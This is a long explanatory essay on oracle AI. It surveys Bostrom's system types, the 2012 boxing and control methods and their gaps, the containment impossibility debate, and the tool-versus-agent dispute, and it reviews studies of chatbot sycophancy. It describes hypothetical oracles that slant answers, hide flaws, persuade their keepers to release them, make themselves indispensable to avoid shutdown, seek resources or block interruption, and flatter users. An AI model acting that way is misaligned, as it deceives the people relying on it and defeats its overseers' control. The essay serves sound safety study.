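# Oracle AI: can a machine that only answers questions be safe, and can it solve humanity's hardest problems?

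## What is an oracle AI, and why would anyone want one?

An oracle AI is a proposed kind of artificial intelligence that only answers questions, leaving people to decide what to do with the answers. A pocket calculator already does this for arithmetic, but an oracle AI would answer questions on almost any subject better than the best human experts. The appeal is that people might gain such a system's knowledge without letting it act. Philosophers and AI researchers have argued for more than twenty years about whether a very capable oracle would be safe and how much its answers alone could achieve.

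LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, a reference page on a web forum about reasoning and AI, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A reader of Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work, pointed out that "oracle" means something different in computability theory, where it is an imaginary black box that instantly solves a mathematical problem, possibly one that no computer could solve. By December 2005 the name was in use on a mailing list about advanced AI, where Michael Wilson called the oracle Bostrom's preferred option. Bostrom (2005) replied in *Re: Passive AI* that "preferred" might be too strong, since he had no settled opinion, but he made the case for an oracle anyway. The rival proposal was to give an AI the goal of remaking the world in line with what humanity would, on reflection, want, but nobody knew how to write that goal down. Bostrom thought it looked easier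 to specify a humbler goal, such as finding the most accurate answer possible in five seconds, using only certain circuits and sources of information, and printing it on ten pages.

The definition that later writers lean on comes from Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, for whom an oracle is an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". The word "except" matters a good deal there, because giving an answer is also a way of affecting the world. The three authors also make some assumptions about how engineers would build the thing:

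- The oracle runs on a limited physical substrate, meaning a particular set of machines in a known place.
- Its operators can easily reset it to an earlier state.
- Its background information about the world sits in a store that it can read but cannot change.

The last two assumptions work together, since storing the knowledge separately means a reset erases only the oracle's memory of what has happened since it started. But these assumptions are about the hardware and how it is operated, and they don't specify what goes on inside the machine, in particular whether it has goals.

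### Agents, goals and rewards

An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes, and its goal is the outcome, or the ranking of outcomes, that guides the choice. A chess program is an agent in a very small world. It compares the available moves by where each is likely to lead and plays the most promising one. In the textbook version, an agent assigns a value U(o) to every possible outcome o and estimates the probability P(o | a) that the outcome will follow from each action a. For each action, it multiplies the value of every outcome by its probability and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total. Real systems only approximate this, but it is what people usually have in mind when they worry about "agents".

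Engineers seldom write a goal into a modern AI system by hand. Instead, they train the system, often with rewards, which are scores for its outputs. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the system so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The reward shapes behaviour, but it need not become the system's goal. If raters reward a chatbot for answers they like, the chatbot may learn to be accurate, to flatter, or to do some mixture of the two that nobody intended. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) cites human evolution as a precedent, since evolution selected humans purely for how well they replicated themselves but produced a species with drives of its own.

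Almost any goal makes resources and survival useful to an agent. An agent trying to cure a disease and an agent trying to prove a theorem will both do better with more computers, money and electricity, and both will fail if somebody switches them off before they finish. Researchers call acquiring resources and staying switched on instrumental goals, because the agent pursues them as means to something else, without anyone having to program them in.

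Even an oracle whose only goal is to have correct beliefs would benefit from more computing power. According to LessWrong, it might work out that it could answer a question more accurately by turning all the matter outside its box into computing hardware, which would kill everything alive. Bostrom's limits of five seconds and named circuits are meant to prevent this, but he notes that the plan works only if people can state such limits safely.

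The argument applies to agents. A spreadsheet is not an agent, and it has no use for extra electricity because it has no goal. The argument becomes frightening only when an agent is capable enough to find and carry out a plan to acquire the resources. This explains the interest in superintelligence, a system much more capable than the best humans in practically every field. No such system exists, but Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom see no strong reason to think that human ability is the upper limit. When Bostrom writes "oracle" without qualification, he means a question-answering system that is superintelligent in all domains.

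### Oracle, genie, sovereign, tool

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses oracles alongside three other types of AI system. The differences are easiest to see if we imagine a health ministry asking each one for a cure for Alzheimer's disease.

An oracle would return a document. It might describe a molecule, how to make it, the reasons to expect it to work, and the side effects to look out for. The ministry's scientists would read it, decide whether to believe it, and do the rest themselves.

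A genie executes commands. It would order the chemicals, run the laboratory, recruit the patients, and then stop and wait for its next instruction.

A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to pursue broad and perhaps very long-range aims, so the ministry might never need to ask. If its mandate were to improve human health, it could start working on Alzheimer's on its own initiative, or decide that another disease should come first.

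A tool, or tool AI, works out and displays options and leaves it to people to act on them. For the ministry it might screen a library of molecules and show a ranked list with the predicted effects of each. That sounds a lot like the oracle, and the two do overlap. Bostrom's tool has no goals by design, whereas an oracle might be a goalless tool of this kind or might be a full agent whose only permitted action is to answer. (Whether a tool could stay a tool once it became powerful enough is a long-running dispute.)

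Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 15*, written for an online reading group on the book, suggests that the scheme reflects two scales, which are how far the system acts on its own preferences and how much continuing say humans have in what it does. A sovereign is high on the first and low on the second. Oracles have no single position on these scales, since some are a kind of tool and others a kind of tightly constrained genie. Arbital classifies oracles as genies.

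The boundaries are also thin in practice. A genie that is only ever told to answer questions is effectively an oracle. People could also ask an oracle for the easiest way to get something done and then follow its instructions, or ask it for the source code of a genie. Bostrom concludes that the types hardly differ in what they would ultimately make possible, but they do differ in which precautions people can take, and an oracle is the easiest to seal off from the world. A genie with its own laboratory saves some time and trouble compared with an oracle that prints a blueprint, but people lose the chance to inspect the blueprint first, and Bostrom doubts that the trade is worth it. Grace is less sure that others would accept the delay. She argues that systems that must wait for human approval may lose out to systems that do not, even if the harm from waiting is small compared with the catastrophe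 it might prevent.

### Predictions and problems

People can ask an oracle to predict what would happen if they took some action, or to solve the problem of how to achieve a goal. Bostrom's 2005 message already contains both kinds of question. He thought it would be good to hear from a superintelligence what various courses of action would lead to, and he also imagined asking it for drugs to cure cancer.

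When someone asks an oracle for a prediction, they specify an action and the oracle works out the consequences. For example, a city council might ask what a charge on cars entering the centre would do to traffic. In the notation used above, the council has fixed a and wants P(o | a). If the council instead asks how to halve its traffic, it has given the oracle a problem to solve. The oracle must then search through all the things a city could do for one that makes that outcome likely. This search is most of what an agent does when it chooses an action. As Bostrom describes it, the remaining difference is that an agent would carry out the solution it found, while an oracle reports it to the user.

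Asking an oracle to solve problems offers bigger benefits than asking it for predictions, but also leaves more room for nasty surprises. If a council asks how to halve traffic, the oracle could suggest driving away half the population, which is probably not what the council had in mind. With predictions, people at least come up with the options. The two kinds of question overlap, however. The council could ask for predictions about a thousand schemes and pick the best, solving its problem by doing the search by hand. Every solution also includes a prediction that the plan will work.

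Oracles also differ in the form of their answers. An oracle restricted to yes-or-no questions can reply with a single bit, plus a few more to indicate how confident it is. That is enough for many predictions, but not to describe a cancer drug. Open-ended questions have countless true answers, most of them useless, and Bostrom notes that an oracle answering them needs some measure of which truths are informative or relevant.

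LessWrong attributes a different, older classification to Luke Muehlhauser, who based it on a draft by Daniel Dewey. It separates oracles that have goals from those that are merely very elaborate calculators, and divides the calculators into three types. An advisor takes in data about the world and works out what people ought to do. A question-answerer takes in data and a particular question and computes the answer. A predictor takes in data and gives a probability for each way the data might continue.

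The advisor is the most demanding of these, because "what ought we to do?" leaves the machine to choose the ends as well as the means. The council that wants less traffic has already chosen its goal. An advisor would need a full account of human values to determine whether that goal was worth pursuing. It is also hard to build a question-answerer that avoids this difficulty, because anyone could ask it what we ought to do.

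### Is a chatbot an oracle?

A chatbot looks much like an oracle from the outside, since it accepts questions in ordinary language on nearly any subject and replies in text. Bostrom called a search engine a very partial oracle in 2014, and a chatbot goes well beyond that because it can explain, calculate and write a proof on request. Its inner workings also resemble Dewey's predictor, because a language model first learns to estimate how a piece of text will continue.

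It also meets some of the 2012 assumptions, more or less by accident. Much of its knowledge comes from a fixed body of text, much like the stored snapshot of the Internet that Bostrom imagined as an oracle's library. The numbers inside the model normally stay the same while people talk to it, and each new conversation starts from the same model, which is nearly a reset. But companies run large numbers of copies in data centres around the world, give many of them a memory that persists between conversations, and connect them to the live web.

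The larger difference is that chatbots now take actions as well as answer questions. Developers wrap the model in a scaffold, which is ordinary code that calls the model repeatedly and can pass its outputs to other tools. This lets the system run programs, edit files and send messages. If someone asks it about trains to Paris, it may buy a ticket. In Bostrom's terms, such a system is a weak genie. Developers also reward these models for finishing tasks and pleasing users, not only for being correct. The models are not superintelligent in the sense defined above, because they outperform human experts at some kinds of work but still make mistakes on tasks that people find easy.

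### Two hopes and two doubts

Supporters of oracle AI hope it will solve problems that people have failed to solve. Bostrom imagines a mathematics oracle that could instantly answer almost any formal question that all mathematicians, working together, could answer in a century. If something similar were possible in medicine or economics, the gains against disease, poverty and climate change could be enormous. The main doubt is whether answers would be enough. If an oracle designed a drug, people would still have to test it, manufacture it, pay for it and get it to patients. Some problems, perhaps including climate change, may persist more from a lack of agreement and political will than from a lack of knowledge.

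They also hope an oracle would be safe. An AI that takes no action cannot seize a power station or run a laboratory, and a goal limited to answering questions looks easier to specify than one that covers the whole world. Bostrom saw the oracle partly as a first step. People could ask it how to build more ambitious systems, and what would happen if they did, before launching anything they could not take back.

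Some doubt that an oracle would be safe, because its answers affect the world through the people who act on them. Wilson wrote in the 2005 exchange that if you ask an oracle for a plan, it gets to reshape reality with you as its intermediary. Yudkowsky adds that a system needs goals to find good answers, so an oracle that is harmless because it isn't an agent may not be possible.

Even defenders of oracle AI have been guarded about its safety. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom say only that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI and that it remains potentially dangerous. In a companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013), Armstrong judged oracles not particularly safe but strictly safer than general AIs. In his 2014 book, Bostrom left open whether an oracle would be safer than a sovereign, because an oracle would give great power to whoever asked the questions,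 and that person might be corrupt or foolish, while a well-made sovereign could resist capture by any one group.

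## If it only answers, how could it do harm?

An oracle affects the world whenever somebody acts on its answer. Doctors who only write prescriptions similarly affect their patients, though they may never touch the medicine. An answer can also make itself true, as when a forecast of a bank run starts one. In the notation used above, the action a is "print this text" and the outcome o is the state of the world after people have read it. If the oracle assigns values to those outcomes, it chooses what to print the way any other agent chooses what to do. Denying it robots and an internet connection leaves it fewer possible actions, but it could still print an enormous number of different texts.

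### Four routes to harm

Suppose the health ministry asks its oracle for a cure for Alzheimer's disease and receives a document. That document could lead to harm in at least four ways.

The oracle could slant its answers to serve its own goals. A drug it designed might work, but the manufacturing instructions might call for a network of automated laboratories that the oracle expects to control later. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong warns of brilliant technology with hidden flaws that nobody can detect. He also imagines an oracle persuading its keepers to release it by offering a world without poverty or disease, or becoming so important to the economy that nobody dares to switch it off. In a role-play that he cites, Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and persuaded the human gatekeeper to release him in three games out of five. This is weak evidence about trained staff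 guarding a real system, because there were so few games and the gatekeeper had only $10 at stake.

An oracle might also shape its answer to please the reader. Suppose the ministry's scientists have spent ten years on one theory of the disease. If the oracle has learned from the rewards it got in training that people give higher ratings to answers they agree with, it may overstate the evidence for that theory. This could happen even if the oracle has no plan to take over anything.

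An oracle that works exactly as its designers intended can still cause harm if its true answers help a malicious user. For example, someone who understands how a molecule protects brain cells may also learn how to make one that destroys them.

Finally, the oracle could make an honest mistake. It might wrongly estimate that a dose is safe, and doctors might then give that dose to a million patients. Human experts make mistakes too, but people may stop checking an oracle that has been right for years, and everyone who consults it could get the same wrong answer.

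Of the ways an oracle could do harm, only slanting its answers requires it to have goals about the outside world. Proving that an oracle had no such goals would therefore be valuable, but it would not prove that the oracle was safe to use.

### The control methods of 2012

*Thinking inside the box* examined many ways of controlling an oracle, and Armstrong's companion paper summarises them. Six of the main methods appear below.

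| Method | What it helps prevent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Physical isolation | Operating machinery or escaping over a network | Persuading or tricking the people who read the answers |
| Limits on output | Long arguments and elaborate designs | Misleading short answers, or messages spread over many answers |
| Resetting after each answer | Plans that rely on remembering earlier answers | Harm from a single answer |
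| Rules | Behaviour that the rules correctly describe | Cases that the programmers did not foresee |
| Training by feedback | Behaviour that trainers notice and mark down | Behaviour that flatters or fools the trainers |
| Indifference to whether an answer is read | Choosing answers for their effect on readers | Misuse and honest mistakes |

Physical isolation is the method engineers understand best. Armstrong suggests a cage that blocks radio signals, a concrete bunker, and explosives that a gatekeeper can set off. He prefers crude barriers to clever ones because an AI might hack an advanced lock using a blinking light, but it has no limbs to break down a wall. Isolation rules out the many escape plans that require a factory, but it can't block the oracle's answers, because the oracle is built to provide them.

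Limits on output narrow that remaining channel. An oracle that can reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" conveys at most log₂ 3 bits per answer, or about 1.6. A page of 3,000 characters is 24,000 bits as plain text, so the oracle would need more than 15,000 answers to send that much. If it may give a probability to three significant figures, it has at least 900 possible replies, or nearly 10 bits per answer. Armstrong thinks this extra risk might be worth taking if people then ask fewer follow-up questions. But bits are an imperfect measure of danger, because a wrong or dishonest "yes" to "Should we approve this drug?" can do a lot of damage.

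Resetting the oracle erases its memory of earlier conversations, which makes it harder for it to carry out a plan over many answers. But the people using it still remember those conversations, and their questions reveal some of what happened. If the ministry asks why its second trial failed, the freshly reset oracle learns that there were at least two trials and that the second went badly. Armstrong expects a superintelligence to deduce a great deal from any question, so he also doubts that restricting the information it receives would help much.

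The remaining methods try to change the oracle's goals, or at least its behavior. Programmers would have to define the terms of any rule precisely, including Bostrom's five-second limit. Even "stay in the box" is hard to define. The rule has to let waste heat leave the computer but block a laser beam carrying instructions, and "the oracle" presumably has to include exact and slightly altered copies of its program. If the system discovers a new theory of physics in which electrons do not exist, a rule about electrons may stop restraining it.

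Training by feedback avoids some of this. Trainers reward good answers and the system works out what they have in common, so it can learn concepts that nobody knows how to write down. If it learns the intended concept, it will follow the spirit of a restriction as well as the letter. But the trainers can't easily tell what it has learned, and it may apply the lesson differently after training. Armstrong also points out that feedback gives the system practice at social engineering, because it learns which responses bring rewards and has a reason to study the people who give them.

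Built-in indifference means editing the oracle's goal so that it expects the same value whether or not some chance event happens. If the event is somebody reading the answer, the oracle gains nothing by writing an answer that manipulates its readers. This requires a goal that the designers can find and edit, and a system trained by feedback may not contain one in any readable form. According to Armstrong, it is generally easier to teach a system to behave safely than to write down a goal that would make it do so, but what the system has learned is harder to check than whether it follows a written goal.

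None of these methods does much about honest mistakes, although checking a random sample of answers would help. Output limits give some protection against misuse, since a single "yes" can't contain a recipe for a poison. But a patient user could still assemble one from the answers to thousands of small questions.

Armstrong found the exercise "generally discouraging". He thought that physical controls were necessary but not enough, and that the other methods ranged from insufficient to dangerous. He still favoured oracles, partly because operators can layer several controls. He also argued that groups with very different values would disagree about how an AI that could act freely should behave, but could agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately. Both papers therefore conclude that an oracle may be safer but is still dangerous.

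### What is an accurate answer?

It is easier to agree that answers should be accurate than to specify what "accurate" means. The difficulty Armstrong sees in writing rules applies here too, because a machine can satisfy the wording of a definition without giving people what they had in mind. His example is time, which so many human concepts depend on that a system free to redefine duration could change the meaning of a sentence without changing its words. An oracle could say that a drug is safe "in the long term" and mean only that it is safe for a microsecond.

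Even if the designers require every sentence in an answer to be true, the oracle could truthfully tell the ministry that a drug worked in nine trials and leave out the tenth, in which patients died. If they also require it to include everything relevant, they again face the problem Bostrom raised of how to measure relevance. An answer that included everything true would be too long for anyone to finish reading.

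The designers could instead judge an answer by whether it leaves the reader with correct beliefs. This deals with the missing trial, but the oracle then has to predict how readers will react and choose words that move their beliefs in a particular direction, which are the same skills a manipulator needs. Readers also start with different beliefs, so the answer that leaves a chemist with the most accurate beliefs might mislead a minister.

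A more practical option is to ask people which answers are accurate and reward those. That works well when people can check the answers, but otherwise the reward goes to whatever seems accurate to them, and a pleasing answer may have an advantage over a correct one.

### Evidence from chatbots

Researchers can study this problem in today's chatbots because developers train them partly on human feedback. They call a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear "sycophancy."

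The clearest cases involve facts. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tested whether language models would abandon correct answers under pressure from a user. A Llama model did so in 23–32% of trials and a GPT model in 17–19%. A Qwen model's failures were concentrated in English, its strongest language, which suggests that lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain them.

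Personal advice is harder to mark as right or wrong, so *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares chatbots with people. The researchers gave 11 models a total of 11,587 prompts and counted how often a model endorsed the user's past or planned action, leaving out replies that took no clear position. On 3,027 general requests for advice, human respondents endorsed the action 39% of the time. The models' rate was 48% higher on average, and the paper's chart suggests that this means percentage points. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases, although forum members had judged every poster to be in the wrong. On 6,560 statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models' endorsement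 rate was 47%.

The same team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States to test whether this matters. In one, 800 participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. Those with the supportive chatbot rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined themselves in someone else's dispute. Telling people that the reply came from an AI rather than a human lowered their opinion of it but did not protect them from its influence. Participants also rated the supportive replies as better and said they were more likely to return for more advice, so a company that trains its chatbot on user ratings may end up rewarding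 flattery.

It is hard to decide how agreeable an adviser should be. In a letter to *Science* quoted by Simanaitis (2026), Shaoshuai Meng, a life scientist at Peking University, called sycophancy a predictable by-product of the signals used in training. In their response, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues accept that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant, and expect different amounts of agreement from each. Their finding held up when they used the judgments of paid online workers instead, though I think the design has a bigger limitation.

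The experiments compared a supportive chatbot with a disapproving one but didn't include a group that received no advice, so they can't show whether people would have been better off without the chatbot.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) did include such a group in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each, drawn from a set of 30 that included investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, some talked to an ordinary chatbot, and some talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

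The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial leaning. Even so, people who started with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided alone. Of the 249 researchers surveyed before or alongside the study, 82% had predicted the reverse. Accuracy also improved slightly on the tasks with a correct answer. People who used the more sycophantic chatbot converged less, but they did not end up further apart than those who decided alone.

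These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, because a flattering adviser can be worse than a frank one but better than none. The studies also cover different subjects, and people may be less open to correction about a quarrel with a friend than about an investment. The two studies differ on whether the market rewards flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful, and a comparison of 102 other models showed no trend towards greater sycophancy over time. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already flatter people about as much as people like.

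Their explanation for the convergence is that users expect some flattery and allow for it, while still learning from the facts and counterarguments in the reply. This is mildly encouraging for oracles, but only if users know roughly how large the bias is. In the experiment, sycophancy weakened the benefit more when it exceeded what people were used to. Users of a new and much more capable oracle would have little experience to help them judge its bias.

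### Could a program check for harm in advance?

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no general procedure can inspect every possible program before it runs and block it if it would cause harm. This limits how far engineers can rely on inspection if training can't guarantee an AI's good behaviour.

The proof builds on a result that Alan Turing published in the 1930s. Some programs finish, or halt, and others run forever. Turing showed that no procedure can take any program and any input and always determine correctly which will happen. Alfonseca and colleagues connect this to harm as follows:

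1. Assume that a perfect harm-checker exists. Given any program and input, it always finishes and correctly reports whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I, in isolation from the world, and then carries out some harmful act.
3. The new program reaches the harmful act only if T halts. It is therefore harmful if T halts and harmless if T runs forever.
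4. Give the new program to the harm-checker. Its verdict reveals whether T halts. Since this would work for every T and I, the checker would solve Turing's problem, which is impossible. So the perfect harm-checker can't exist.

To apply this to superintelligence, the authors assume that such a machine could run any program and would take in data as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that no algorithm can guarantee its containment in every case. They allow for approximate checkers with some error rate, possibly a very small one. They note that people run billions of programs without proof that they are safe, and are confident for practical purposes that their phones will not start a nuclear war. But the authors doubt that the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence.

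*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, accepts the mathematics but objects that engineers need to check only the program they are building, not every possible program. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is predictable, and researchers have proved much more complicated programs correct, including an operating system. Engineers could also design an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, in which case the assumption about superintelligence would not apply to it.

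Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They argue that proofs of correctness work only for restricted programs with restricted inputs, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change could not work under such restrictions. But their theorem doesn't establish that a useful machine can't be restricted in this way. CSER has the stronger argument about what is mathematically possible, though it concedes that a complex AI may be very hard to predict in practice.

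Oracles raise a further difficulty that has little to do with Turing. In the proof, the harmful act is a step in the program. But an oracle only prints text, and whether that text is harmful depends on who reads it and what they do next. Even if engineers could prove that an oracle would print a particular chemical formula, they would still need to know whether the reader would use it to treat patients or to poison someone.

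## Must a good question-answerer become an agent?

An oracle with no goals of its own would have no reason to slant its answers or escape from its box, so engineers could do without many of the controls described above. People have often proposed building one, arguing that a machine that only answers questions doesn't need goals. Yudkowsky wrote *Dreams of Friendliness* partly in reply to them, arguing that an AI needs goals to decide how to think.

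Suppose the health ministry asks its oracle for a cure for Alzheimer's disease. The oracle has to decide which studies to read closely, which ideas to pursue and when to drop them. It then has to pick a reply from all the texts it could print, nearly all of which are useless. A system that reliably picks one of the few good ones must be steering towards them somehow. In Yudkowsky's view, the goal of answering questions therefore leads to subgoals, such as finding better problem-solving strategies, acquiring information and improving the system's own code.

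People overlook this, he suggests, because answering a question can feel effortless. If somebody asks you the time and you say "7:30", you don't notice wanting anything. But you had to turn your head, a skill you learned as an infant, to look at a watch you had bought.

It is hard to deny that finding good answers takes a search, or that more information and computing power would help. The dispute is over whether a system whose search would benefit from these resources will therefore try to obtain them. If so, a capable oracle will tend to behave like an agent even if nobody wanted it to.

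Yudkowsky claimed that confining a powerful search to answering questions is a large technical problem in itself, though he did not conclude that oracles are impossible. In his example, the designers assign infinite negative value to any effect on the world other than the answer. But a spinning hard drive slightly moves nearby objects, and such disturbances can grow into large ones over time. Every option therefore scores minus infinity, and the rule gives the machine no basis for choosing among them.

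### Karnofsky's route planner

Holden Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, questioned whether a capable AI had to be an agent. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was reviewing the research institute where Yudkowsky worked. His example was Google Maps, which considers many routes, scores each by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. It plans journeys better than he can. But a driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it, and the program has no reason to trick anyone into following its advice.

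In Karnofsky's scheme, an agent and a tool both start by calculating, from a fixed set of data D, which action A would give the highest value of some quantity P. The agent then carries out A, while the tool reports A along with its likely consequences and other actions that score well. He thought programmers could nearly always separate the calculation from what follows it, so they could leave out the instruction to act. The tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate deception. He considered it a category error to say that such a program "wants" a high value of P.

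He complained that earlier writers had skipped this possibility. He read *Thinking inside the box* as assuming that an oracle was an agent in a box.

*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum user's repost of this part of the review, includes his answers to three objections. Some people had told him that a tool would need to collect data. He replied that it could work with the data it had and recommend collecting more, perhaps with a short list of approved actions, such as querying a search service. Others expected powerful AI to come from a program that rewrites its own code. Karnofsky thought that engineers could run such a process for a fixed number of rounds and get a new tool at the end. The third objection was that people would build agents anyway, to gain power over their rivals. He replied that anyone that reckless would probably also ignore theories of how to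 build a safe agent, so security measures would be needed to stop them.

### Plans too complicated to check

Yudkowsky answered later in 2012 that a route planner is a misleading model for a machine that solves problems people can't. Google Maps doesn't examine every route, and no planner could examine every possible treatment for a disease. A planner needs shortcuts to narrow the options, so its answer depends on those shortcuts as well as on P.

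For the hardest problems, the machine would also have to invent the shortcuts. Yudkowsky's example was the Rubik's Cube, where researchers took 15 years to prove that at least one position needs 20 moves, and another 15 to develop a program that could solve any position in 20 moves or fewer. A machine that outdid them would have to do original research and write new programs. That work would give it far more freedom than a program has when it compares roads on a map.

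Reporting the plan is also difficult. If you ask a chess computer why it recommends a pawn move, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. If an oracle tells the ministry that a DNA sequence codes for a protein that cures cancer, the ministry's scientists may not be able to confirm even how the protein will fold without trusting another AI. If the designers required plans that people understand, the machine would have to choose its explanations by their effect on somebody's beliefs, which raises again the problem of defining an accurate answer.

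Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that most software consists of tools. Cars adjust their fuel mix and trading programs place orders without a person approving each action, because getting approval would take too long.

None of this shows that a tool must turn into an agent. In the comments on Karnofsky's review, one commenter said that Yudkowsky's institute considered any sufficiently advanced tool indistinguishable from an agent. Yudkowsky replied that he did not believe this himself. He agreed that tools might have some safety advantage, but thought the mathematics would be nearly as hard to get right for a tool as for an agent, even though "tool" sounds safer in English.

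### Tasks that come to an end

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler gives a different reason to doubt that capable systems will seek resources. He accepts that resources are worth seeking for many goals, but only if those goals have no limits on their scope or duration. A translation system's task ends when it has translated the text it was given. Doing that well may require deep knowledge of history, law and chemistry, but owning a data centre next year wouldn't help with the task. Developers also want translations to be quick and cheap, so they tend to train out any computation that doesn't help.

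Drexler thinks a large collection of such services could do nearly everything people want from superintelligence. To design an aircraft, for example, one program would discuss the requirements with the customer and another would turn them into a technical specification. Others would generate designs, simulate them and score them, and the customer would choose one. Separate systems would build better versions of these programs, so a design program would not need to modify itself.

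Drexler also suggests how to keep an adviser from manipulating its client. The system could judge each plan by what would happen if the client adopted it, ignoring how likely the client is to do so. A plan would then gain no advantage from being easy to sell. But he admits that developers competing for customers may still end up with systems that give appealing but harmful advice.

The argument is convincing for translation, but less so for a question like how to cure Alzheimer's. More data and computing power would improve that answer, and the work could go on for years. A developer can impose a deadline, but then the safety comes from the deadline, which someone could later extend. The pressure for efficiency also removes only the waste that developers notice.

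Drexler warns that even under his approach, services might start to behave like an agent when they interact, and he sees no clear boundary between agents and other systems. People could also use the services to build dangerous agents on purpose. In a later post, quoted in a forum comment titled *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he describes a world in which such agents could emerge fairly easily.

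### Searching for answers and acting on the world

Yudkowsky's disputed step depends on which options a search considers and how it ranks them. A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard method for finding routes, keeps a list of junctions to examine next. For each junction n, it adds g(n), the distance travelled from the start, to h(n), an estimate of the distance remaining. It then examines the junction with the lowest total. The program may make thousands of choices this way. A faster computer would help it, but getting one is not an option on the list, and the formula would give the program no reason to choose it.

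If a research program can send messages, spend money and run experiments, and it ranks each possible step by how much it would improve the final answer, renting a thousand computers could easily come first. So could preventing people from interrupting the work. Drexler gives a similar warning about a system that can read and write on the internet and aims to move as much money as possible into certain accounts. It might bet on a fall in share prices and then cause one by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid.

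So a search leads to this kind of trouble when its options include things that affect the world and it considers those effects when ranking them. The hard drive in Yudkowsky's example doesn't meet these conditions. Every computation has physical side effects, but a program that ignores them when it chooses isn't aiming at any of them.

It is harder to keep a powerful oracle on the safe side of this line than a route planner. An oracle's answers always affect the world through their readers, so which side it falls on depends on how it ranks possible answers. Engineers wrote the A* formula by hand, but whatever ranking a trained model uses is spread across billions of numbers that nobody can simply read. If training rewarded the model for pleasing people, it may have learned to rank answers by their effect on people. Scientist AI, a design by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, is an attempt to train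 a predictor that never gains from such effects. An oracle that does original research may also write its own programs, and those programs could have options that the oracle's designers never listed.

### Why people might choose agents anyway

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people who can build safe tools will still prefer agents, because agents are worth more to their owners. He also expects agents to be better at answering questions.

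The economic argument for agents starts with customers, who want results more than advice. Someone who asks for directions wants to reach the destination, and an investor wants profits. Waiting for human approval also takes time. If a person accounts for half the time a trading system takes to reach a decision, even infinitely fast software would only double its speed. The delay matters more as AI improves. If an AI proposes a step in ten seconds and a supervisor takes ten minutes to approve it, removing the supervisor makes the process 61 times faster.

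The supervisor may also stop contributing much. Branwen describes "advanced chess", in which people compete with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves the programs suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes, such as misplaced clicks, increasingly decided games. But chess has an agreed goal. Where the goal is not agreed, a supervisor who can't improve on an AI's choices might still be needed to judge whether it is pursuing the right one.

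Drexler expects the pressure to hand decisions to AI to be strong in tactical work, such as missile defence and rapid trading, but weak in strategic decisions, where there is more time and mistakes do more harm. He argues that an AI able to make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so leaders can keep their authority without giving up much.

Branwen's argument about intelligence bears more directly on oracles. A system can learn much faster if it chooses what to learn from. Suppose a chemist wants to find the dose at which a drug becomes toxic, to within a thousandth of the possible range. If she picks all the doses at random beforehand, she will need on the order of a thousand tests. If she always tests the midpoint of the remaining range, she needs about ten, because each result halves the range. In general, reaching an error of ε takes about 1/ε random tests or log₂(1/ε)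 midpoint tests.

Branwen finds opportunities for such choices at every level of an AI system, from its internal calculations to its interactions with the outside world. The table gives an example for each level and shows how far its effects reach.

| What the system chooses | Example | Effects outside the computer |
|---|---|---|
| What to concentrate on, and for how long | Spending more time on a difficult step in a proof | Negligible |
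| Which stored examples to learn from | Practising on images that it often mislabels | Negligible |
| How to design a better system | Trying out different network designs | Indirect, through a more capable successor |
| What information to request | Querying a search engine | Usually small, but the requests reach other people's computers |
| Which experiments to run | Moving a robot arm or testing a drug | Potentially large |

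Most of the research that Branwen cites belongs in the first three rows. It shows that good choices make a system better at answering, but choosing which sentence to reread is very different from taking over a laboratory. His case for outside action is strongest where existing data can't settle the question. A robot arm that moves at random may never grip anything, so a recording of its movements would contain no successes to learn from. Nor can a system learn from reading how a new drug affects patients if nobody has taken it. Armstrong takes a similar view in *Tools versus agents*. He thinks tools work well for finding routes, but an agent is much more useful for complex plans that involve research and experiments. A tool could still recommend each experiment and wait for people to run it, as Karnofsky proposed, but progress would be slower.

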